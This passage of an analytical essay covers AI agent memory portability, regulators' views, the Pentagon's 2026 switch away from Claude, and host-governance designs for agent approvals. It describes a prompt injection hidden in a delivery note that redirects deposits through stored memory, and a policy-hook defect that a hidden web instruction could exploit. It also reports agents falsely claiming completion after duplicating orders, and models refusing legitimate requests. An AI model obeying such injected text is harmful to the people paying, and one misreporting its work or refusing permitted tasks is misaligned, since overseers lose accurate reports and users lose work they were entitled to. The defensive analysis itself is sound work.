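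The Autorité recommends fully applying the existing rules and trying guidelines or structured talks with companies before any new legislation, which should come from the European Union. A guideline confirming that an agent on a provider's servers counts as a cloud service under the Data Act would probably help the joinery most.

The Autorité de la concurrence's fifth recommendation, on portability, is addressed to the companies. *AI agents*, the English announcement, urges them to adopt technical and contractual terms that let outside agents work with the services of large integrated companies, and calls for "effective data portability between AI agents". The full opinion adds that outside developers need complete, up-to-date documentation. The recommendation sets no deadline, and a company that benefits from lock-in has little commercial reason to follow it.

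### Portable memory as an aid to oversight

If the owner can keep most of her agent's memory when she switches, she can more easily act on a report that the model is unsafe. In Burnat and Davidson's model, easier switching would also give her more reason to monitor the agent.

She could benefit from an export even if she stayed with the provider. If she found the entry "owner has approved all orders up to €5,000" when the limit is €2,000, she could correct it before the agent acted on it. She could also give the file to an outside evaluator, who has no access to the provider's servers.

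Portable memory can also help locate a fault. If a new agent with the same memory places the same bad order, the memory is a likely cause. If the new agent orders correctly, the old model or its runtime is the more likely cause. An owner who couldn't move the memory would have trouble telling these causes apart.

### What else may travel with it

The import tools rely on a summary written by the customer's old model, which matters most if she no longer trusts that model. It might leave out its own mistakes or present a guess as something she told it. To check the summary, she also needs the downloaded conversations, and few people will read eighteen months of messages to verify two pages.

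A summary can also disguise an attack. Suppose hidden text in a delivery note told the joinery's agent that deposits should go to a new bank account, and the agent stored this as a fact. The summary might then read, "Deposits to the timber merchant go to the account ending 4471." The new provider's agent might have rejected the hidden text in the original note, but the instruction looks more trustworthy in a summary that the owner pasted in herself.

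A safer format would record where and when each entry originated. The new agent could treat entries from emails and web pages as unconfirmed, and ask the owner before relying on any that affected payments or recipients. She would be more likely to check ten such entries than six hundred notes about suppliers and timber. Imported text should never grant permissions by itself, and transferring approvals and unfinished orders needs separate controls.

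Memory contains information about other people too. The joinery's agent has a record of which foreman refuses substitutes, and it may have stored from an email that a supplier's manager is ill. Moving the file gives that information to a company neither of them has any connection with. Under the GDPR, the right to portability must not adversely affect the rights of others, but a copy-and-paste tool can't enforce this. An import screen could at least list the people named in the memory and let the owner remove what the new agent doesn't need.

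These dangers are reasons to make the exported file readable, so that somebody can find false entries and private details. Both are just as harmful if they stay with the old provider, so they are not a good reason to keep memory locked in.

### Whether regulators should act now

In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, written for the Open Markets Institute, Colville (2026) argues for intervention. He notes that all the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026 and want people to shop, book travel, read news and deal with government through a single assistant. A company controlling such an assistant could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour its partners or use what it knew about each customer to set prices. Colville also fears that the company would have political influence, since its assistant would select the news people received.

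He accepts that these risks are lower when users can easily change agents, but he thinks the largest technology companies start with advantages that others cannot match. By his count, Google's assistant draws on 29 of the company's own products and Microsoft's on 18. A portable memory would not give a competitor the same connections, so the Autorité also recommends interoperability.

ICLE argued for restraint in its submission to the French inquiry. It expects AI to develop differently from social networks, because one person gains little when another joins the same assistant. New companies still attract investment and many assistants specialise, so a single winner seems unlikely. ICLE acknowledges that waiting too long could let harmful conduct become entrenched, but warns that acting too early could suppress experiments with product design. In a separate white paper, ICLE says that competition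 law may be slow but can adapt to new conduct, whereas sector-specific rules are rigid.

The Autorité partly agrees. It found no direct network effects among AI agents and thinks this may help newcomers. But a user's own history can tie her to an agent even if nobody else uses that agent, and ICLE's evidence about new entrants has little bearing on this. Ten new companies could compete for first-time users without making it any easier for the joinery to leave its current agent.

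ICLE's warning about rigid rules applies more strongly to a compulsory memory format than to a right of export. Nobody yet knows the best way to store an agent's memory, and a format fixed in 2027 could hold back better designs. A duty to export memory as readable text, with dates and origins, would leave companies free to store it however they liked. It would also do little harm if the market turned out to be competitive without it.

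On November 16, 2026, Britain's four main digital regulators, which cover financial services, competition, communications and data protection, published an open letter about personal agents such as Meta's Muse. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reports that the regulators told companies launching agents in Britain to approach them "early and openly", and complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". In October, the regulators had issued a joint statement that existing law applies to AI agents.

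The four regulators have reason to act together. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) cites an example from their earlier joint paper, in which a single retail assistant raises concerns for all of them. Two of them could disagree about memory. The competition regulator, the CMA, wants strong interoperability standards so that consumers can switch between systems, while the data protection regulator has to consider the foreman whose habits would be passed to another company along with the joinery's files. If a provider shows them its export tool before launch, they can agree on what the exported file should leave out while the design is still easy to change.

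## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The French inquiry described what users lose when they change agents but didn't estimate how much. Some evidence comes from the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War), which removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks during 2026. Its leaders imposed the change on staff and contractors who often wanted to keep Claude, and some of those workers told reporters what they were losing.

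The Pentagon had not found Claude unsafe. It objected to two limits that Anthropic placed on the model's use.

### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a tool for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

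The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. Anthropic's policy for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

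The software did not enforce these limits. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so it had no direct way to check whether the Pentagon kept its promise.

The Pentagon still found the limits unacceptable. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that many uses fall into a grey area and that negotiating them one by one would be unworkable. The official also acknowledged that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut Anthropic off.

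On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The removal order and the courts

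The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, a period that ended on September 1.

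Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations on March 26, but left the Pentagon free to change providers by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court as reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war to protect one company from a "relatively contained" financial risk.

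The final rulings also differed. On August 27, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation before her. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

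### What staff and contractors had to replace

Installing a different model was the easy part of replacing Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it takes minutes, and a person close to Palantir called it simple in the article. The Pentagon already had a procedure for replacing models, because Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic instead trains a new model to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test how it responds to realistic prompts before approving it.

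The prompts and workflows around the model took more work. Maven used many that Palantir had built with Claude Code, according to a Reuters report published in March by Air Force Times. One person familiar with the system said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, so it had the money and a strong reason to do the work.

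Staff also expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some tasks Claude had handled went back to people using Microsoft Excel, and developers lost Claude Code, which they had widely used to write software. These agents probably had limited powers. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. An organisation whose agents placed orders or changed records would also have had to move permissions and unfinished actions.

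Retraining affects safety as well as cost. Users learn by trial and error which prompts a model handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that after the change, users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This would affect the heaviest users most, because they had learned the most about Claude's faults. Monitoring is therefore weaker just after a switch, even if the new model is better on average.

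The replacement also required recertification, the security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

Agencies that didn't need to keep the same work going stopped using Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten companies backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement.

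Some contractors probably removed Claude from more of their work than the designation required. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers later described a much narrower restriction in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

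### The forecasts and the outcome

*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, predicted in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

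In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which relies on a memo obtained by Breaking Defense, says this is earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. But the 180 days in the March order also ended on September 1, so the Pentagon may have already extended its deadline.

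The Pentagon narrowly missed the original deadline. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) doesn't specify whether Michael was counting systems, users or tasks. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could include the hardest ones to move.

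On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and that the change had no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with published weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If Sankar was right, the replacement took at most seven and a half months from Trump's order.

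That is well short of 12 to 18 months, but it doesn't prove Saunders wrong. He was describing replacing one system with another, whereas Maven stayed in place and only the model and some software around it changed. The Pentagon also had unusual control over the timetable because it approves the systems on its own networks and could prioritize these approvals.

Reluctance also slowed the work. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to wait, hoping for a settlement. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The seven and a half months therefore include time that people spent waiting, so a customer whose staff wanted to leave might have moved faster.

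Nearly everyone who described the change had a stake in how difficult it appeared.

| Account | Who gave it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Certification could take 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security | His company is a government contractor, and long migrations can mean more work for contractors |
| Claude was better than the alternatives | Unnamed staff and IT contractors | They would have to relearn their tools and rebuild their work |
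| The transition has "been great" | Emil Michael | He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the designation, and a court was about to rule on it |
| There was no operational impact | Shyam Sankar of Palantir | Palantir had to rebuild Maven, and he credits its commercial growth to letting customers switch models |
| The measures could cost Anthropic billions | Anthropic | It needed to prove serious harm to obtain an injunction |

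Sankar's claim and the complaints from March may both be true. The military could have carried out every planned operation while its analysts spent longer on each report. Testing this would require comparing how long the same analysis took, and how many errors it contained, before and after the change. None of these accounts gives those figures, or the staff hours and invoices needed to calculate what the move cost.

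The comparisons between models are also weak evidence. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But newer models improve on older ones whoever makes them, so users may have preferred ChatGPT partly because it was newer. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

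Another official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for offering no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The Pentagon had run training with GenAI.mil staff on building agents in July, so access may have varied. The complaint is mainly about the software around the model, on an unclassified platform that Michael's 90% didn't cover.

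Seven and a half months would be a long time to keep using a model that was actually dangerous. The Pentagon could wait that long because Claude worked well, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran after the designation. A customer that discovered its model was deceiving it would have to stop using the model at once, as the personnel office did, and go without one until a replacement was ready.

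### Leaving a provider because of its safety limits

The Pentagon left its provider because it considered the provider too careful, whereas advocates of easy switching expect customers to leave providers that are careless. A provider's restriction lasts only while it is less of a burden to the customer than switching would be. The joinery's owner faced the same comparison in deciding whether to leave a faulty agent. If switching were easier, customers would leave over smaller restrictions, and a provider that expected this might not impose them at all.

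Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. But competition didn't immediately remove every limit. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hurriedly added protections against surveillance after a public and internal backlash. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

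Most of the threatened damage to Anthropic came from the wider penalties, not the loss of the Pentagon as a customer. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on dealings with contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor but condemned the wider penalties. Rules that make switching easier would help a customer change vendors without giving it any power to damage the old vendor's other business.

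Even so, other providers will have noticed the penalties. In a brief to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 people working in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI systems. If they're right, the penalties may weaken safety limits at companies that have no dealings with the Pentagon.

Keeping customers locked in to preserve such limits would be a mistake, because the same lock-in would protect a provider whose model was unsafe, and a provider can abandon its own limits for a better contract. A host that the customer controls can keep rules in force when the model changes, but only if the customer wants those rules, and the Pentagon wanted them removed. Congress could have prohibited the two uses, and the prohibition would have applied to Claude and all its replacements.

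### The danger of a supplier that can refuse

According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were a risk because a vendor that restricts the military's lawful use of an essential tool gives itself a place in the chain of command. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions.

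Michael's account of the negotiations helps explain the Pentagon's worry. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. During an attack, the military might not have time for such a call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive once questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, though the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

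In his memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But evidence before the district court showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the military's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage future versions before delivering them.

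Testing reduces that danger but can't eliminate it, since a model may behave well in every test and still fail under conditions nobody tried. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public statements.

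The D.C. Circuit's majority was more sympathetic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic's lack of remote access doesn't resolve this concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without a signal from its maker. Similarly, in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

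Those refusals came from the model. The two disputed limits existed only in a contract, so removing them would not have made a model less likely to refuse. Testing models before deployment and keeping a second one in reserve would protect against refusals whatever the contract said.

In September Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". With several approved models, the Pentagon can replace one that refuses, fails or proves unsafe, but it has to test them all and its staff have to learn each one's faults. Each provider also has less power to insist on a safety limit, because the Pentagon can send the work to another.

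### What a small customer could not have done

The Pentagon kept working copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off. The joinery rents its model over the internet, so its provider could end the service during a dispute, and the agent would stop that day. The owner could partly protect herself by running a model with published weights on her own computer, or by negotiating a notice period.

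The Pentagon could also set the terms of its departure. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the six months, though Amodei had already offered several times to help with a transition. Hegseth also had a legal power that no private customer has. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the government used a rarely invoked security law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

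Other companies did much of the work of replacing Claude. Palantir had to rebuild its own software, and contractors had to report how far they depended on Anthropic and begin removing its products. Several leading AI companies wanted the Pentagon's business, so they had reason to help it switch. A provider would be unlikely to send engineers to help a business with twenty employees do the same. The help may have made the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir, whose software stayed in place and now gives Maven's users access to the replacement models.

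Small customers have less to move. The joinery has no classified network to recertify, and rewriting its prompt might take only a few days. But it has no staff to test several models in advance, and if its owner disagreed with her provider about a safety limit, she would have to accept the limit or leave without help.

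## Two designs that keep the rules in place when the provider changes

The Pentagon could change models and keep Palantir's Maven, the software around them. The joinery has no such software of its own. Its €2,000 limit, past approvals and unfinished orders are stored in the provider's product, so a new agent would start without them, or with a copy that it might misread. Two papers from November 2026 propose that customers keep this material under their own control. Majid's Host Governance Contract specifies what the controlling software must do. Waghmare and Sufi's Open Process Control Plane (OPCP) is a working program with test results, though they haven't yet tried it with an AI agent.

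### What an approval covers

As Majid's comparison showed, an approval that covers a single tool call in one product may cover a whole session in another. Some approvals last even longer. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a longer-lasting approval of file edits ends with the session, but answering "don't ask again" to a shell command creates a rule that applies to every later session in that code repository. Cloudscape, a design guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an "always allow" button that covers every future use of a tool in all conversations.

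The products also differ in who decides whether an action goes ahead. Claude Code has a mode in which a second AI system reviews actions in the user's place, and OpenAI (2026) describes a similar mode for Codex. In Amazon's AgentCore, a policy engine decides, but customers can mark a policy as log-only, in which case the engine records the decision without enforcing it. An investigator who found a denial in such a log could easily conclude that the action never happened.

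Even the form of an action can change from one runtime to another. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) points out that one runtime may publish data by running a shell command, while another calls a tool and a third moves a hosted session to its next step. A rule that blocks the tool call would not block the shell command. A new agent with the same tools can therefore work under different rules, although nobody decided to change them.

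### The Host Governance Contract

Majid divides an agent system into a runtime, which plans the work, and a host, which holds the authority. (This is the deployer's host, not the application that MCP calls a host.) The runtime proposes an action, and the host decides whether to allow it, sends it or has a trusted service send it, and records what happened. A customer can then replace the runtime and keep the host. An enterprise platform, a gateway or a code editor could all serve as hosts.

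The host keeps five linked records. The right-hand column applies them to an oak order that needs the owner's approval because it exceeds €2,000.

| Record | What it establishes | At the joinery |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime binding | Which runtime the host accepted, in which version and for what work | The first provider's agent may prepare timber orders |
| Governed run | Whose authority the agent is using, and its limits | The owner's, up to €2,000 without asking her |
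| Action revision | The exact operation proposed | Oak for €3,400, delivered to the workshop |
| Decision | Who or what allowed it, under which policy and until when | The owner approved it, for today only |
| Execution record | Whether the host sent it, and what anyone knows about the result | Sent at 9:20, no reply, outcome unknown |

The contract places eight obligations on the host:

1. Identify everyone involved, and record for whom the agent works and within what limits.
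2. Treat the ability to use a tool as separate from permission to use it, and authorise each new recipient of protected data.
3. Check a person's own authority separately from her approval of an action, and never accept an automated review where the policy requires a human one.
4. Tie each approval to the exact content of the action, so that a material change needs a new decision.
5. Send each approved action at most once.
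6. Record an uncertain outcome as unknown, and block work that might repeat the action or depend on it.
7. Protect the history and keep it readable, including after upgrades.
8. Define what cancelling, revoking and replacing a runtime do to unfinished actions, and stop the old runtime from sending anything before the new one starts.

The host has to enforce all eight even if the runtime doesn't cooperate. The customer still chooses the policy, so the owner could require approval for every order or for none.

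### One order and two agents

Majid illustrates the contract with a purchasing officer whose orders need a manager's approval. The same steps work at the joinery, with invented amounts.

The agent proposes an order for €3,400 of oak, delivered to the workshop. The host locks the supplier, the amount, the address and the account that will place the order. It checks whether the agent may order from this supplier, then whether this order needs the owner's approval. The order does need approval, so the host's decision is "wait", and it sends nothing until she answers.

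After she approves, the agent learns that the fitters want the oak delivered to a customer's house and changes the address. Because the address was part of what she approved, the host treats the order as a new revision and asks for her approval again.

After her second approval, the host writes an admission, a record containing a dispatch right that permits one attempt to send this order. Immediately before sending, the host checks again that the approval is still valid and that nothing blocks the order. It marks the dispatch right as used, in storage that survives a crash, and only then sends the order. If the host crashes between marking and sending, the order may never have left, but the host still won't send it again. Majid prefers having somebody follow up on a missing order to risking a duplicate.

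The connection fails before the merchant replies. The merchant may still have processed the order, so the host records the outcome as unknown and blocks actions that could repeat the order or depend on it. By default, the block covers everything the host governs in that run of work. The host may narrow it only if it has reliable rules about which actions conflict. Without such rules, a lost reply about an oak order would also stop the agent from ordering glue.

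The owner now changes providers. The host first blocks the old agent from sending anything more, and decides separately whether the new provider may receive the joinery's supplier prices. The new agent reads the stock sheet, finds no oak and proposes the same purchase under a new number. Software that checked only for repeated numbers would let it through, but the host holds it because the first order is still unresolved. The host then queries the merchant's system, finds the first order there, records the evidence and marks the second proposal as superseded. If the joinery later needs more oak, that will be a separate order with its own approval.

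According to Majid, a change of runtime preserves governance only if six conditions hold. "Create order" must mean the same operation as before. The agent's permissions, and the list of companies that may receive the joinery's data, must not grow unnoticed. Approved revisions and used dispatch rights must stay recognisable, so that nobody can use a right twice. The host must still be able to identify who or what made each decision, under which policy and until when. An unknown outcome must still be treated as unknown until evidence settles it. Unfinished orders and holds must survive the handover, with the old agent still shut out. These conditions allow the new agent to support fewer tasks than the old one, or to plan them differently.

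All of this depends on three assumptions. Every action the contract claims to cover must pass through the host, so the agent can't have the merchant's password or another route of its own. The host's records must be protected against secret changes and against being replaced with an older copy. And the record of each used dispatch right must survive a crash. Using these assumptions, Majid sketches proofs that a proposal never authorizes itself, that an approval doesn't cover changed content, and that recovery never restores a used right. The paper reports no implementation or measurements.

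### Whether a careful agent could manage alone

Checking the merchant's order list before ordering again can prevent duplicates, but it misses orders that are still on their way, so even a good model might need this machinery. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services, many of which failed to reply or returned errors. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, frontier models instructed to act exactly once nearly always checked first, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, their check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

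Those models also had the information that they had just sent something. A replacement agent lacks this information unless somebody provides it, so the joinery's host would be useful even with the best model available.

But Li's results also reveal a weakness in the handover above, since the host's query could reach the merchant before the delayed order does. Li proves that a policy of checking and then resending can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on the delay. In simulations with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes. An empty order list is therefore weak evidence that an order failed, and a strict host would keep the hold until the merchant confirmed the failure. An owner with idle fitters might override the hold, which the contract permits as long as the host records her decision.

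A better remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving system treats any repeat as the same request. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key or changed it.

A small change in a prompt's wording can lead a model to make that mistake. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one after a simulated timeout. Luna recovered safely with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the irrelevant key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". The related models Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. The host could avoid the problem by storing the key and attaching it itself,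 which would also keep the key available after a change of agent. The merchant's system would still have to accept keys, and no host can arrange that alone.

### How OPCP works

OPCP also sits between an agent and the services it uses, which Waghmare and Sufi call suppliers. A supplier may be an outside company's tool, an internal system or a team of people, and needn't be the AI model. The business's own files hold the process, the data that each call may reveal, the authority policy and the supplier configuration. Replacing a supplier should change only the supplier configuration.

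For each call, OPCP first removes any data that the call's contract doesn't list. An authority gate then applies the policy. Next, OPCP rules out suppliers that fail any of seven conditions, which include having an active contract, storing data in a permitted place and being in working order. It chooses among the rest by a fixed preference or a score, and logs the requests, decisions and replies.

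The authority gate grades actions by how reversible they are, using classes from *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a companion paper by Waghmare and Sufi. The classes distinguish effects that a business can reverse exactly, can only compensate for, can reverse only with difficulty, or can't reverse at all. The paper warns that an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone. Somebody also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and a way to protect any work done since.

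If a supplier definitely refuses a request, OPCP tries another. If the supplier may already have acted, OPCP stops, records which supplier to ask, and sends any retry with the same key to that supplier.

### What the OPCP tests found

Waghmare and Sufi ran the program on one workstation with scripted requests, simulated suppliers and no language model. Their main experiment compared OPCP with three other policies. One was a similarly cautious program built from standard techniques, another tried the next supplier after every error, and the third stopped after every error. They tested each of the four policies on 12 kinds of situation, with 50 variants of each, for a total of 2,400 episodes.

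When a supplier clearly refused, OPCP completed all 50 cases through another supplier. When a supplier acted but its reply never arrived, the program that always retried caused a second supplier to act too in all 50 cases, while OPCP never did. However, when a request timed out before the supplier had done anything, OPCP completed none of the 50 cases immediately, because it can't distinguish that timeout from a lost reply. The program that always retried completed them all safely. OPCP also produced duplicates in all 50 cases where it retried with a supplier that ignored keys.

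The cautious program built from standard techniques matched OPCP in every situation. A competent engineer could therefore get the same protection against duplicates without adopting OPCP. The two programs shared some components, so their matching results aren't independent evidence that either is correct.

In each of 60 episodes, a second experiment killed the program partway through a call, then restarted it with the order of preferred suppliers reversed. All 60 ended with a report of success, but 25 had produced a duplicate.

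| When the program stopped | Records in memory | Records on disk, supplier recognises repeats | Records on disk, supplier doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the supplier acted | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After it acted, before its reply | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After OPCP had the reply, before the caller did | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

OPCP keeps these records in memory by default, which violates Majid's third assumption, that the records survive a crash. This setting accounts for 20 of the 25 duplicates. Saving the records securely to disk added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical call, so there is little reason to keep memory as the default.

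OPCP also checks the evidence that a replacement supplier is acceptable. The process, data rules and authority policy must be the same as before, the new supplier must conform to the contract, and its result must match the expected one in every test case. Waghmare and Sufi fed the checker 160 artificial records, and it accepted four. One of the four contained no test cases and passed because an empty list satisfies any rule about "every case". The rule is also strict for work that involves judgement. If the joinery used its forty old purchasing decisions as the test, an agent that got 36 right would fail, even if the joinery was already using it.

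### The oak order under each design

OPCP alone would not have stopped the second oak order. It identifies a repeated request by its key, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the same request can take effect twice if it is sent again under a new key. Majid's hold is meant for this case, since a new agent will give its proposal a new number.

OPCP has the better rule for retries. If a merchant honours keys, resending an order with its original key is safe, however late the first attempt arrives. OPCP permits this, whereas Majid's host is never allowed to send the same approved action twice and has to look for evidence or obtain a new decision. A combined design could hold the new agent's proposal while resending the first order with its original key.

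Neither paper shows what happens when a business changes its AI model. Waghmare and Sufi swapped simulated tools behind a script and did not test whether a new model would plan as well as the old one.

### Actions that don't pass through the host

Neither design constrains an agent that can reach the merchant without going through the host. Some products make this unavoidable. If a provider runs the whole agent on its own servers and reports actions afterwards, the host can record them but can't prevent them. Wang proposes labelling every approval with how enforceable it was, so that anyone writing an incident report can tell whether the host could have stopped an order or only received a report of it.

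Existing checks often provide only partial coverage. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether one policy produced the same decision at four places in a system Shaw had built: inside the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy, and at a hook that a coding agent calls before using a tool. Where two places could handle the same request, their decisions matched in all 1,865 comparisons, apart from one defect. But the hook couldn't handle 77% of the cases that the policy could judge. Most of that gap came from how Shaw had configured the tests, and the rest came from limits of the hook itself.

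Because of the defect, the hook never checked a request against the policy if it contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. By default, the hook then failed to stop the call, while under other settings it refused the call without recording a decision. An ordinary order would not contain a number that large, but a web page could contain a hidden instruction for an agent to put one in a request.

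A host also can't control what a provider does with data it has already received, such as the joinery's supplier prices.

### Depending on the host

A customer who adopts a host can change agents more easily but may find the host hard to leave. The host will contain the approvals, holds, history and passwords, which are much of what once tied the customer to its agent. Palantir is in the host's position at the Pentagon. Majid's contract describes how to replace a runtime but not how to replace a host.

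Large vendors already sell products that could fill the role. Microsoft (2026) offers Agent 365 as a "control plane" for its own and its partners' agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checking policies at a gateway outside the agent's code. A vendor that sells both the host and the agents has a reason to make its own agents the easiest to connect.

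Portable policies would reduce this dependence. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is an open-source format for rules about what an agent may do, with checks at eight points from startup to shutdown. A customer could take those rules to another runtime without rewriting them. But each check relies on the host to supply the history, including past approvals. The joinery could therefore use the format to move its €2,000 limit, but not the record of its unresolved oak order. To stop depending on the host, a customer also needs to export those records in a form that another host can interpret.

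A small firm could probably afford the licence fee. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) lists a price of $15 per user per month, with no fixed limit on how many agents a licensed user can oversee. That comes to $180 a year for the owner alone or $3,600 for all twenty employees. AWS charges by use. But Majid finds that existing products lack an explicit agreement about what survives a change of runtime, so the subscription wouldn't provide the whole contract. Somebody would still have to define which orders conflict, keep every password away from the agent, and investigate each unknown outcome. Neither paper measures that work, and a business with no technical staff would have to pay someone to do it.

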